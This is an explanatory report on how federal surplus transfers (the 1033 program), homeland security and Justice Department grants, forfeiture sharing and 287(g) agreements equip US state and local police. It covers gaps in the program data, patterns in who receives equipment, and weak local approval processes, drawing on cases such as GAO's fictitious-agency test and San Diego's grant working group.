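# How federal grants and surplus transfers equip state and local agencies, and what that teaches about subsidizing AI

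## How federal equipment and money reach state and local agencies

The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, most of which belong to cities, counties and towns. State and local taxpayers pay most of their costs, but the federal government has long contributed. It gives police departments and sheriffs equipment that the military no longer needs, pays for purchases through grants, shares the proceeds of property seized in joint cases, and lets local officers search federal databases. Emergency managers and transit agencies also receive some of this grant money.

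Americans have argued over these programs for decades, mostly about armored vehicles and rifles. The debate now includes artificial intelligence, since the same grants can pay for drones and face recognition software. Any plan to help a county or a small police department obtain AI systems raises the same questions as the older programs: who gets the equipment, who approves it, who keeps track of it, and whether it does any good.

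### From the drug war to Ferguson

The surplus program began with the defense authorization act for fiscal years 1990 and 1991, in which Congress let the Defense Department (which the current administration calls the Department of War) transfer excess property to federal and state agencies for counter-drug work. Congress extended this temporary authority several times, then made it permanent and opened it to law enforcement generally in section 1033 of the act for fiscal 1997. The Law Enforcement Support Office (LESO), part of the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), runs the program. The name "1033 program" comes from section 1033, according to the program's official page, *LESO Public Information*.

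Homeland security grants grew out of two bombings, at the World Trade Center in 1993 and at the federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026), Congress responded in 1996 with a program that helped more than 150 cities prepare for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. After September 11, 2001, Congress spent far more and created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which manages the grants. DHS says it has spent more than $65 billion on preparedness since 2003.

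As American forces left Iraq in 2011 and thinned out in Afghanistan, the military had thousands of mine-resistant trucks it no longer needed, and LESO began transferring them to police departments and sheriffs, including some in very small places. The transfers drew modest attention until August 2014, when a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, and television showed officers in armored vehicles pointing rifles at protesters. President Obama's order of January 2015 covered grants as well as surplus property. His successors have revoked, restored and again revoked the limits he set, while Congress has written some of them into law.

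### The channels today

A police department that enrolls in the 1033 program can request equipment the military has declared excess. More than 8,800 agencies have enrolled. The program buys nothing for them and instead passes on property that the military might otherwise destroy. The Secretary of Defense decides which kinds of property are suitable. The statute favors requests for counter-drug, counter-terrorism, border security and disaster work, and gives the highest preference to requests for vehicles such as high-water rescue trucks.

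LESO transferred $164 million worth of equipment in fiscal 2025, out of $8.4 billion since the program began. Both figures use original acquisition value, the price the military first paid, so an old truck is counted at its price when new. The DLA reports that small arms make up less than 2 percent of equipment transferred and tactical vehicles less than 1 percent. It does not state whether these are shares of items or of dollar value, and the difference is large because one armored truck can cost as much as thousands of pairs of boots.

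An agency comes to own some types of transferred property but not others. Rifles, armored vehicles and other controlled property stay on LESO's inventory, and the agency must return them when it no longer needs them. Tools, office supplies and other non-controlled property become the agency's property once it acknowledges receipt. In both cases, the Defense Department may not spend money on the transfer. It offers the property "as-is, where-is", and the recipient bears every cost from then on.

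Homeland security grants provide money, which reaches local agencies through the states. The main one, the Homeland Security Grant Program (HSGP), has three parts. Congress sets a formula for the State Homeland Security Program. DHS picks the cities for the Urban Area Security Initiative (UASI) by assessing terrorism risk in the 100 largest metropolitan areas. Customs and Border Protection determines the shares for Operation Stonegarden, which funds border security. Only a designated state agency may apply, and it then makes subawards to cities, counties and tribes. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program*, the notice that opened the latest round, offered $1.064 billion: $584 million for UASI, $394 million for the state program and $85.5 million for Stonegarden. Recipients can spend the money on planning, staff, equipment, training and exercises, but not on firearms or ammunition.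 The grants run for three years, after which a city that bought a bomb robot or a radio network has to pay for upkeep from its own budget or win another grant.

Current federal funding exceeds annual appropriations. The Security Industry Association's *What the One Big Beautiful Bill Act Means for the Security Industry* (2025) counts $2.575 billion in extra state and local security grants in that year's budget law. This includes $500 million for drone detection and $450 million for Stonegarden, more than five times Stonegarden's yearly budget. Under draft text from the Senate Budget Committee, the State Homeland Security Grant Program would distribute the money, which would remain available until September 2029.

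The Justice Department has its own grants, and the best known is the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (Byrne JAG). It is a formula grant, which means that a fixed rule does the deciding. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) lays out the steps:

1. The bureau computes each state's share from its violent crime and its population, weighted equally.
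2. It raises any state that falls below 0.25 percent of the national total to that minimum.
3. It splits each state's award, 60 percent to the state government and 40 percent to local governments.
4. It divides the local part according to each place's violent crime over three years.

If the last step gives a town less than $10,000, the state gets the money instead and must spend it on such towns or on the state police who serve them. JAG money can pay for personnel, equipment, training and information systems.

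Solomon and Pearl (2026), in *DOJ Budget in Focus*, put JAG at $295.6 million for fiscal 2025, money that states and cities were still waiting for in April 2026. The Justice Department's Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) Office has about $157 million for its hiring program, which pays for officers. Both sums are much smaller than the total for earmarks, which members of Congress write into the budget for named recipients in their districts, without a formula or competition. Congress earmarked a record $938.4 million of Justice Department money for fiscal 2026. About 70 percent went to law enforcement and prosecution, and radios, patrol cars and surveillance technology were among the most common purchases. The two House members with the largest totals, about $22 million each, were the chair of the subcommittee that writes the department's budget and another member of that subcommittee.

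Forfeiture brings in more than JAG does. When local officers help in a federal case that ends with the government keeping someone's cash or property, the federal agency can pay their department a share, a practice called equitable sharing. The Justice Department's *Equitable Sharing Payments Grand Total of Cash and Sale Proceeds* shows $453.8 million going to agencies in the states in fiscal 2025. A separate Treasury fund paid out $36.0 million, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Treasury Forfeiture Fund's Financial Statements for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Each agency's share is based on its part in the case, so the amount depends on what officers seize, not on crime or need. The Justice Department also used to pass on some forfeited cars and other goods, but it ended those transfers in 2023, according to its *Justice Property Transferred to Non-Federal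 Agencies by Type*, and agencies now receive only money.

The remaining channel gives agencies information, with no equipment and often no money. The FBI runs the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an index of fugitives, missing people and stolen property that agencies at every level search and add to. The FBI official in charge of it told a House subcommittee in December 2024 that it handles an average of 10 million transactions a day and that a sister system holds 86 million criminal fingerprints (House Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of the Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Division*, 2025). The FBI pays to run the central system and sets the terms of use, while local departments pay for their own terminals and staff.

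A 287(g) agreement goes further and gives state and local officers the legal power to enforce federal immigration law. The police department or sheriff signs with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and nominates officers, and ICE pays for their training, according to ICE's *Delegation of Immigration Authority Section 287g INA* (2025). Ramm (2026), in *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies*, tracked the agreements listed on ICE's website. On December 1, 2026, there were 2,836, of which 2,067 used the Task Force Model, which lets officers make immigration arrests outside the jail, up from 522 in September 2025. ICE has also approved a face-matching app for the officers it deputizes. NPR's *Partnerships between ICE and local police surge, report finds* (2026) cites a count by FWD.us, a group that campaigns for immigration reform, that ICE deputized more than 29,000 state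 and local officers between January 2025 and October 2026, compared with the 11,600 deportation officers it employs.

DHS reimburses local agencies that hold delegated immigration powers under the 287(g) program for officers' salaries, and makes further payments based on how many of the immigrants identified by ICE they arrest, according to *DHS introduces program to reimburse 287(g) partner agencies for officer salaries* (Putman, 2025). *A Texas Police Department Got $100K After a Single Immigration Arrest* (Hinkle, Barer and colleagues, 2026) found that Texas departments were spending the money, which comes with few restrictions, on equipment and vehicles. One sheriff's office received more than $205,000 after making 54 arrests in about six months, most for minor traffic and vehicle violations.

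### What a free item does to the decision to acquire it

Suppose an item's purchase price is P, its later costs (transport, storage, fuel, repairs and training) total C, and the most an agency would pay to have it is V. An agency spending its own money buys the item when V ≥ P + C. A 1033 transfer cuts P almost to zero and leaves C unchanged, so the agency accepts when V ≥ C. The program therefore changes the outcome for items where C ≤ V < P + C.

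Suppose an armored truck costs $500,000 new and $60,000 to collect, repair and run over the years a department expects to keep it. A sheriff who thinks the truck is worth $100,000 would not buy one but would accept one for free, because the department would then pay only the $60,000.

That is not necessarily waste. V depends on an agency's budget as well as its needs, and a poor county on a flood plain may have excellent uses for a high-water truck that it could never afford. Giving the truck away also costs the federal government little if it would otherwise be scrapped, and on that reasoning even a modest benefit justifies the transfer. But V leaves out harm to people outside the agency. A sheriff deciding whether to take a free armored vehicle considers its value to the office and the bills the office will pay, but not the harm to residents who end up facing it at a protest. A high purchase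 price normally keeps agencies from acquiring most such equipment, whether or not anyone has considered those residents, and it usually forces a budget vote as well. When the equipment is free, someone has to weigh the harm to residents deliberately.

Grants also affect P, but only for items on the allowed list and only while the grant lasts. HSGP requires no cost share, so a county that gets a subaward can pay nothing toward the purchase, whereas it would pay a quarter under a program with a 25 percent match. HSGP excludes firearms, and JAG excludes most vehicles other than police cruisers unless the department grants a waiver. These exclusions tilt purchases toward the items that remain eligible. Unlike most surplus property, a grant can in effect pay for something other than the item it buys. A city that was going to buy new radios anyway can use the grant for them and spend its own money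 on something else.

An additional database search costs an agency almost nothing from the start, so staff time and the rules limit use. In the 287(g) program, the federal government now pays recipients to use the capability it gives them, and part of the pay rises with use.

### Who checks the holder

Critics often object that these programs put capabilities in the hands of less accountable actors. Here, a less accountable actor means a recipient that faces weaker outside checks on a capability than the body that first held it. Whether a given police department meets this definition is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a rifle and a database.

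Federal agencies are under several kinds of permanent oversight. Most departments have an inspector general, who audits and investigates from inside and reports to both Congress and the department's head. In the routine Treasury audit, for example, an outside accounting firm hired by the inspector general found the forfeiture fund's financial statements fair but its controls over one set of disclosures deficient. That audit checked the fund's books and would not show what a sheriff bought with his share. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own audit agency, examines whether programs work. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to publish a notice describing each system of records they keep on individuals. When the FBI updated its notice for NCIC in May 2026, it published the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's daily journal, and gave the public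 30 days to comment. Congressional committees can also question officials. At the December 2024 hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Andy Biggs, charged that the FBI had quietly revised its 2022 figures from a 2.1 percent fall in violent crime to a 4.5 percent rise, and the responsible official had to answer under oath.

These checks are all weaker in practice than they look on paper. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and the thoroughness of a hearing depends on the committee that holds it.

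Most of that oversight does not reach local agencies. The Privacy Act's notice rules do not apply to local police departments, and no federal body can watch 18,000 agencies as closely as a committee watches one bureau. Even reporting crime data to the FBI is voluntary, although an agency that reports nothing cannot qualify for JAG. According to Biggs, 12,725 of the 19,139 agencies enrolled in the FBI's reporting program submitted data in 2022.

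In other respects local agencies are much closer to the public. A city council votes on the police budget every year in a public meeting, and a mayor or city manager can usually fire the chief. Most sheriffs are elected, unlike the director of the FBI, though a county board that dislikes an elected sheriff's choices can often do little beyond trimming the budget. State public records laws let reporters and residents request contracts and policies, but the results vary considerably by state. For JAG, federal law also requires that the council or its equivalent have 30 days to review an application before it is submitted.

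The council's control over an agency depends on controlling its money, and some of these channels weaken that control. A forfeiture share goes to the agency that worked the case, and surplus equipment may never appear in the budget as a purchase. Federal payments can also change what a council thinks it is voting on. According to Hinkle and colleagues, the police chief in the Texas suburb that collected $100,000 after one arrest had presented the partnership with ICE to the town council as a financial boon.

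Courts are in one way harder on local officers than on federal ones. If a city police officer violates someone's constitutional rights, that person can sue the officer for damages under an 1871 civil rights statute, subject to a defense called qualified immunity, and can sometimes sue the city as well. The Supreme Court has left almost no room for the equivalent suit against a federal officer. But when it comes to military equipment, the Army is more restricted than local police. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids the Army to enforce domestic law, so a rifle transferred from an Army depot to a sheriff's office goes from an organization that can hardly ever legally use it on Americans to one whose job may require it.

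The immigration statute treats a local officer deputized under a 287(g) agreement as acting under federal authority when a court decides liability. A person whom that officer wrongly arrests on immigration grounds may therefore have to bring the much weaker suit available against a federal agent instead of the one available against a city police officer.

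## Finding out who received what

Judging a recipient's accountability requires knowing who it is and what it holds. Anyone can download a list of 1033 transfers, but no such list exists for equipment that agencies buy with federal grants. This probably helps explain why researchers have studied the 1033 program so much more.

### What the public file contains

The federal government kept no record of past inventories before 2014, according to Ayse Eldes and Kenneth Lowande, two University of Michigan researchers writing in Good Authority (2020). Several news organizations obtained the current inventory that year. NPR's copy grouped the equipment by county and did not name the agencies that had it, according to Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020). DLA released more detailed data in November 2014, and Congress required publication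 in the defense act for fiscal 2016. The act called for a website covering controlled property and its recipients, pending requests, and the reports agencies file, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2016 Changes to DOD's 1033 Program*.

DLA now posts a new file every quarter. In October 2016 its page, the Law Enforcement Support Office's *LESO Current Accountable Property* (2016), included pending requests. The June 2026 page lists shipments and cancellations but not pending requests, so residents who want to know what their police have requested must ask the police.

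Each row lists an agency, an item, a quantity, a shipping date, a price, the 13-digit stock number that the military uses for that kind of item, and a demilitarization code, which indicates how tightly the Defense Department controls the item. The price is the original acquisition value of a single item, so a row for five rifles at $500 represents a total of $2,500. *Defence Logistics Agency's LESO program*, an online guide to the data, cites 2020 correspondence with LESO for this definition. LESO also explained that whoever turns in an item supplies its price, so identical-looking items can have different prices. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) does not estimate what items are worth today because many are decades old and the work would not be cost-effective, according to its *Then and Now* (2020).

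Non-controlled items, which carry the code A, or Q with a second code of 6, stay in the file only briefly. According to the guide, LESO said in 2022 that they drop off after one year. The Defense Logistics Agency now says that it removes them once the recipient acknowledges receipt. If the practice has changed along with the wording, a 2026 file covers fewer months of items such as boots and blankets than a 2020 file, and comparing the two would show a false drop in transfers.

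Aircraft, however, stay on the books whatever their code, and LESO keeps some other expensive items there at its discretion, with no fixed threshold. A cargo plane that the Arizona Department of Public Safety received in 2015 was still in the file in 2022, listed at $17 million, a tenth of the value of everything LESO transferred in fiscal 2025. Equipment that goes to a federal agency leaves the books because the agency becomes its owner, as GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) notes.

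The file has no information on condition or use. A DLA fact sheet for Congress classed about 36 percent of the equipment as new and the rest as used, according to LAist's *Militarized police?*, but the file doesn't show which items are which. LAist also reports that police in Glendora, California, received two armored vehicles in 1997, drove one on dozens of SWAT operations and stripped the other for parts. A list of transfers would count both vehicles without showing this difference. *Inside the "black box" of 1033 Program military equipment use* (Koslicki, 2023) had to survey departments to learn how they use their equipment, and was the first study of its kind with a national sample.

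An auditor who wants to reconstruct what an agency has received could work like this:

1. Collect every quarterly file since 2016, including those that survive only in web archives.
2. Multiply each price by its quantity, and separate the non-controlled items from the rest.
3. Match the agencies' names by hand to the FBI's list of police departments.
4. Compare each file with the next to see what arrived and what disappeared.
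5. Ask the agency, and the coordinator whom the governor appoints to run the program in the state, why items disappeared.

Matching names takes the longest. According to the University of Michigan's *Enforcing Inequality*, DLA gives agencies no unique identifier, repeats some entries and leaves obvious errors in others. The project set aside eight months to add 13 new files to its database. Researchers who skip this work can get the wrong answer. *Fatal outcomes of militarization* (2021) ran the same kind of analysis on raw and cleaned data. In the raw data, departments that received more valuable equipment killed slightly fewer people. In the cleaned data, that relationship disappeared, and departments that received more items killed modestly more people.

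*1033 Program data for studying Policing and militarization*, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University lists among its research, gives researchers a cleaner, open database structured for analysis over time and by category. It cannot supply the inventories that the government failed to keep before 2014.

### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the 1033 program differ by billions of dollars. DLA reports $8.4 billion. In *Police safety, killings by the police* (2021), the economist Federico Masera counts $130 million for 1997 to 2009 and an average of $226 million a year for 2010 to 2014, or about $1.26 billion over 18 years.

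Comparing the two requires an estimate of DLA's total as of 2014. The total was just over $6 billion in October 2016. Congress had RAND, a research institute, evaluate the program. In *An Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Excess Property Program*, Davenport, Welburn and colleagues (2018) found that agencies received nearly $1.2 billion of non-controlled and $775 million of controlled property in fiscal 2015 to 2017. Two-thirds of that sum, about $1.3 billion, covers the two years before October 2016. Subtracting it leaves about $4.7 billion, still nearly four times Masera's figure.

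Most of the remaining gap comes from what Masera's data leave out. Non-controlled items had mostly disappeared from the records before anyone copied those records. Masera also studied only local agencies, while DLA's total includes federal and state ones.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| DLA total through September 2016 | $6.0 billion |
| Subtract fiscal 2015 and 2016 | $4.7 billion |
| Keep only controlled property (39 percent of value, from Davenport and colleagues) | $1.8 billion |
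| Remove federal agencies (15 percent of controlled value, from GAO) | $1.6 billion |
| Masera, 1997 to 2014 | $1.26 billion |

State police forces and equipment that agencies had returned before 2014 could account for the last $300 million or so. This check is rough because the percentages come from 2013 to 2017 and may not hold for the 1990s. The totals measure different things, and the check still suggests that neither is badly wrong.

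The gap matters most for the early years. Masera describes the program as practically inactive until 2009, and MacNevin (2016), a DLA writer, also calls its first decade "fairly quiet" in *Shedding Light*. Yet a 2014 list would look almost the same if the decade had been busy but departments had mostly taken office furniture and had since sent back their rifles. Police Chief Magazine's undated *Obtaining Excess Department of Defense Equipment* counts more than 8 million items worth over $633 million in ten years. Those years must have ended before 2014, because transfers in 2014 alone came to $980 million. If most of them fell before 2010, Masera's $130 million is only a small part of what went out.

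DLA's published total has not kept up with its transfers. An earlier version of the Defense Logistics Agency's *Public Information* page gave the same figure, over $8.4 billion, when fiscal 2022 was the latest year. Adding fiscal 2025 alone would bring it to nearly $8.6 billion. "Over $8.4 billion" is still true, but the difference between two years' published totals doesn't show how much was transferred in between.

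The figures for vehicles look just as contradictory. Masera finds that military vehicles made up 55 percent of the value by 2014, while DLA puts tactical vehicles at less than 1 percent. DLA must be counting items, because 1 percent of $8.4 billion is $84 million and 55 percent of Masera's total is almost $700 million. The average non-controlled item in RAND's figures cost the military about $545. In 2014 the sheriff of Champaign County, Illinois, requested a mine-resistant truck (MRAP) worth $733,000, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Vehicles, rifles and tools* (2024). The truck cost about as much as 1,300 average items and made up about four-fifths of the $900,000 worth of surplus that police in the county received.

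Masera's percentage is also biased. It overstates vehicles' share of the program because his total omits most of the cheap equipment. The vehicles in his data come to about 15 percent of the estimated $4.7 billion for all transfers through 2014.

Item counts are even less reliable. GAO found 388,570 controlled items transferred from 2013 to 2015, while RAND found just over 3,000 from fiscal 2015 to 2017. The dollar values are much closer, at $1.07 billion and $775 million. RAND's figures work out to an average of about $258,000 per item, plausible for aircraft and armored trucks but not for rifles, so GAO and RAND probably counted different things.

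### Why one file is not enough

Each quarterly file lists what agencies hold on one day. Many researchers have used such a file to estimate how much a department had in each earlier year by assuming that it has held each item since the shipping date and adding up the items. Masera did this with dollar values.

Suppose a department received ten rifles in 2008, returned five in 2011 and received five more in 2013. A file from 2014 lists five rifles from 2008 and five from 2013. A researcher using only that file would conclude that the department had five rifles until 2013 and then doubled its stock, and would miss the five returned in 2011.

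In *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, Lowande measured how often this happens by using 3.8 million archived records to follow individual pieces of equipment through 22 versions of the file. Agencies returned or destroyed about one weapon in five within five years, according to *Re-evaluating police militarization*, a commentary by the Princeton political scientist Jonathan Mummolo. The University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020) reports that in a typical quarter more than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from the inventories and about 4,000 arrived.

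Lowande found that equipment losses were correlated with policing outcomes, so these errors can push a result in either direction, whereas random losses would mostly blur it. A department might return rifles because crime has fallen, or trade them away because crime has risen and it wants something better. In Good Authority, Eldes and Lowande say there is not enough information to tell which. Any study that builds a history from one file has this problem, including studies that find the equipment harmful. Seven of the 14 papers on the program's effects from 2015 to 2019 directly cited the lists that journalists had obtained and more or less treated them as accurate.

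Using all the files solves much of the problem for the years since 2014, though a researcher still cannot tell whether a missing rifle was returned to the military, transferred to another department or destroyed. Lowande avoided the problem of the missing years by studying the Obama administration's 2015 recall of certain weapons and vehicles, for which the date of the loss was known.

### Who received the equipment

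According to GAO, 96 percent of the agencies enrolled in August 2016 were state or local. Only about a third of enrolled agencies received anything in fiscal 2015 to 2017. These were 2,790 state and local agencies, 174 federal agencies and 22 tribal agencies. Federal agencies took a third of the controlled items in 2013 to 2015, but these were mostly cheaper items, worth 15 percent of the total value.

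Most participants are small. GAO found that 76 percent had 50 or fewer full-time sworn officers, and about 30 percent of the state and local ones had ten or fewer. Citizens Against Government Waste's *Security Weaknesses in Pentagon Excess Property Program* cites High Springs, Florida (population 5,500), which got an MRAP, and Morven, Georgia (population 532), whose police requested bayonets.

Despite examples like these, small departments were somewhat less likely than larger ones to have an MRAP. RAND found that agencies with fewer than 100 officers acquired nearly two-thirds of the trucks, but such agencies make up more than three-quarters of participants. They did have more MRAPs per officer, since LESO allowed one per agency whatever its size. A truck that is a minor asset to a force of 500 may be the most expensive thing a force of eight has ever owned. RAND found no clear relationship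 between an agency's size and what it acquired.

School and campus police are harder to identify. GAO counted university police as local agencies, and readers of the public file have to find them by name. LESO barred K-12 schools in 2016, on the recommendation of a working group that President Obama had set up. President Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, and DLA stopped applying the rules that came from it. The safest way to check whether a school district's police have equipment is therefore to look for the district in the current file.

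Who receives equipment depends mainly on which departments ask for it. LESO officials rarely denied requests in the years after the withdrawal from Iraq, according to Masera, and they told GAO that most denials happened because another agency had already claimed the item. Asking is easier for some departments than for others. In Masera's account, a department had to send an official to one of 69 storage sites to inspect an item, then pay to haul it home. Departments far from a site therefore paid more to get the same free truck, and Masera uses that distance to predict how much equipment each department acquired.

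*Policing Through Subsidized Firepower* (Ramey and Steidley, 2018) compared agencies across the country and found that those with higher violent crime rates were more likely to take part, and so were those with lower drug arrest rates. The drug arrest finding is surprising because Congress created the program for counter-drug work, though a department might enroll because it wants to make more drug arrests.

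After Ramey and Steidley accounted for crime, a department's likelihood of taking part also varied with the Black share of the local population, though not in a straight line. Among departments that took part, the value of what they received each year rose at an increasing rate as the Black and Hispanic shares grew. Ramey and Steidley relate this to "minority threat" theory, which holds that a majority demands more policing as a minority group grows and comes to seem threatening. Their results fit the theory but cannot show police chiefs' motives. The dollar values come from the 1033 records, so gaps in those records also affect the results.

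Welch, Mewhirter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the determinants of support for police militarization among officers*, came closer to measuring motives by surveying officers in one large department. They used random forest models, which combine many decision trees, to find the characteristics that best predicted support for the 1033 program. Being White and expressing animus toward minority communities were both highly predictive. This evidence comes from a single department, and officers do not usually decide what a department requests, but it makes it harder to treat requests as a neutral measure of need.

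*Fatal outcomes of militarization* reports that Burkhardt and Baker (2018) found agencies with a "warrior" outlook, judged from their body armor policies and special units, were more likely to acquire an MRAP. So were agencies that used asset forfeiture. Department representatives generally told RAND that the program gets them things they could not otherwise afford. The Defense Department's inspector general found that several agencies had obtained property that did not support their law enforcement work, according to Government Fleet's *Audit* (2021).

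### Why grant purchases are harder to trace

The 1033 file has faults, but it lists the final holder of each controlled item. The federal award for a homeland security grant instead lists the state and the amount. In areas that receive UASI money, a working group of local officials, such as San Diego's, then helps decide what to buy, and the product may appear only on a city's purchase order. An investigator has to trace the money through each office, under different public records laws, and then do the same in the next state.

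The Immigrant Defense Project's *DHS Open for Business*, produced by a coalition of advocacy groups that wants to end this funding, found that Los Angeles, Boston, New York and Chicago had spent millions of UASI dollars on contracts with companies such as ShotSpotter, Motorola Solutions and Palantir. The report puts the Homeland Security Grant Program at almost $28 billion since DHS's founding, more than three times the original value of everything transferred through the 1033 program. Some of that money goes to emergency management, and nobody has published a national breakdown by item that would show how much bought police equipment.

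Agencies can also use their own money to buy equipment through the 1122 program at the prices the federal government pays. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency found no sustained academic interest in the program and attributed the lack of research to poor record keeping (*The 1122 Program*, 2022).

This gap undermines any study that uses 1033 equipment as its measure of militarization. The Policing Project's *The 1033 program and Police militarization*, which drew on visits to eight police agencies, found that the agencies got military-style equipment from other sources and preferred those sources. A department with nothing in the 1033 file may have bought a new armored truck with grant money, and such a study would count it as having none.

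A 2014 White House review after Ferguson found that federal programs supplying police equipment had no consistent structure or auditing. The interagency Law Enforcement Equipment Working Group then set out common rules for grants and surplus property in its *Recommendations Pursuant to Executive Order 13688* (2015), but the group disbanded after President Trump's 2017 order.

Local records do not supply the missing information. In 2019 the University of Michigan team sent public records requests to every participating agency in Michigan, asking about equipment from programs other than 1033. Some officers knew that their department had received equipment but could not find a receipt or an inventory list, because they had sent the paperwork to the state at the time of purchase and kept no copy.

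## Deciding who may receive a capability and who must approve it

A police chief, a local official, a state coordinator and the Defense Department all give some form of approval before a rifle or a truck appears in the 1033 file. Their approval is useful only to the extent that they check what they are approving. With grants, the people who vote to accept the money often don't know what it will buy.

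### From enrollment to delivery

The 1033 program is open only to government agencies whose main job is law enforcement and whose paid officers can make arrests. The state signs an agreement with the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), and each department signs a matching agreement with a state coordinator appointed by the governor. About 6,300 agencies were taking part in February 2025, according to DLA's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs*. Many of the 8,800 that have enrolled over the years have probably left.

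Missouri is one example of how a state screens applications. Under the Missouri Department of Public Safety's *Missouri LESO Program Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), staff look up the identifier that shows the applicant is a real police agency and ask the state licensing office how many officers the applicant has. They also search the internet for signs of fraud or instability in the police department or the town. A police department needs at least one paid full-time officer. The coordinator can reject an applicant outright and has a reason to be careful, because LESO can suspend a whole state for forwarding an ineligible agency, according to the state's *State Plan of Operation* (Missouri Department of Public Safety, 2025), the agreement that each police department signs.

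Once enrolled, a department browses the military's excess property online and files a request explaining how it will use the item. The state coordinator reviews the request and passes it to LESO, which checks the type of property, the quantity and the explanation. LESO relies on the coordinator to judge whether the request suits the department's size and mission. Missouri tells its agencies that the two approvals together can take one to three business days.

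Quantity limits replace some of the judgment that approving requests would otherwise require. An agency may generally hold one small arm of each type per officer and one Humvee for every three officers. The Missouri agreement allows each agency two armored vehicles, up from the old limit of one mine-resistant truck. A department with one full-time officer could therefore hold two in theory, though the coordinator would have to find the request reasonable for a force that small.

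State and federal reviewers ask whether the agency is genuine and whether the item has a law enforcement use. Neither question is about whether local residents want their police to have the item.

### GAO's fictitious agency

In late 2016 GAO investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency, gave it a website and a mailing address, and emailed an application to LESO. LESO's staff asked them to correct some details, indicated that approval would follow, and approved the application in early 2017. When the staff asked which law authorized the agency, the investigators cited a fictitious provision of the U.S. Code. Looking up the citation could have exposed the deception. According to GAO, LESO's staff never spoke to anyone at the agency, and DLA did not visit applicants' premises at the time.

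The investigators then requested property online and in less than a week had approval for more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs. Some of these could become lethal with parts that anyone can buy. An investigator with false credentials collected the items from three warehouses. Staff at two of them did not ask for or check his identification, and one site gave him 51 infrared illuminators instead of the 48 ordered.

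The test is limited as evidence about local police because federal agencies deal directly with LESO. The investigators never had to get past a state coordinator, who might have noticed a fake police department. However, 32 of the 50 coordinators who answered GAO's survey said more training in reviewing applications would be useful. DLA also pointed out that working firearms or aircraft would have required extra steps, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon fixing problems that let fake federal agency get $1.2 million*.

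DLA accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. It trained warehouse staff to check identification and count items, and from November 2017 it required each federal agency to sign an agreement and have a senior executive appoint a coordinator in writing. DLA's inspector general ran seven probes between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged the fixes effective, and GAO closed its recommendations. A second test by outsiders would be stronger evidence, because the first one succeeded against a program that Defense Department auditors had examined four times between 2003 and 2013.

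### What the law means by local consent

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2016 gave local governing bodies a role in the 1033 program. Under *Excess personal property* in the U.S. Code, a recipient must certify each year, "with the authorization of the relevant local governing body or authority," that it has adopted public protocols for using controlled property, supervising that use and evaluating how well it works. DLA interprets this as local approval to request and obtain controlled property in general. On either reading, one authorization a year covers all of the department's requests for controlled property, although people often describe the rule as requiring the city council to approve each one.

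The words "or authority" also allow approval by a single official. The Missouri agreement lists "city council, mayor, etc." as examples of who may authorize a department, and the state's manual asks for the signature of one local official, such as a mayor, county commissioner or city administrator. A council could therefore first learn about an armored truck when it arrives. A 2022 order by President Biden required departments to notify the public when they requested property, but DLA dropped that requirement in February 2025 after President Trump revoked the order.

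The Byrne JAG rule gives the local governing body 30 days to review a grant application, and residents must have a chance to comment where local law or procedure provides for one. Federal law does not give the governing body a right to veto the application. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a city can apply before the review is finished. The bureau then makes the award but adds a condition withholding funds until the city's chief executive certifies that the review has taken place. A council that objects at that stage has to give up money the city has already been awarded.

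### Who chooses the equipment in San Diego

UASI grants separate the vote from the choice of equipment even further. In the San Diego area, the Urban Area Working Group chooses the equipment. In 2020 it consisted of a police or fire representative from each of the county's 18 cities and the county's director of emergency services. A smaller panel, mostly police officials, scored the requests first. According to La Prensa's *Local Law Enforcement Agencies Have Spent Over $200 Million on Tactical Equipment* (2020), the group had met since 2008 without public notices or published minutes, and its charter declared its documents exempt from the state's public records law.

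The San Diego city council voted to accept $265.6 million between 2003 and 2020, every year on the consent calendar, the list of routine items that a council passes together without discussion. The council's agenda for December 8, 2020 included $16.9 million for "regional projects" without listing them. Three days later the panel considered 70 requests worth more than $21 million and recommended 38 of them, worth $12.3 million. According to Voice of San Diego, a local news site, the council had unknowingly approved the purchase of technology for breaking into cell phones.

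Smaller cities voted on their own shares, and their agendas were just as uninformative. In April 2020 the El Cajon city council accepted a $419,830 grant, and only an attachment disclosed that the money would buy a BearCat, an armored truck. El Cajon already shared a BearCat with neighboring La Mesa. When La Prensa asked how often both cities had needed it at once, the city attorney's office said it had no such records, but that El Cajon was one of only two local police agencies in the county without its own armored vehicle.

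La Prensa also found that agendas described radios more fully than weapons. Chula Vista's council saw an item for $38,617 that named the radio equipment and its manufacturer, and another for $62,815 that omitted the riot gear and ballistic shields it would pay for. The Port District's agenda for a single meeting named the radios but not the BearCat. One such case might only mean that different clerks wrote the items, but the repetition makes an accident less likely.

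The newspaper sued. A lawyer for the regional emergency services organization conceded in court papers that the working group was a legislative body, which meant that California's open-meeting and public-records laws applied to it. The group held its first open meeting in early 2021. An official in the city's homeland security office had explained the secrecy by saying, "We didn't want to give the bad guys the information." That worry is fair for a list of vulnerable buildings but harder to accept for a list of purchases, because the San Francisco Bay Area's equivalent committee was already publishing its purchases.

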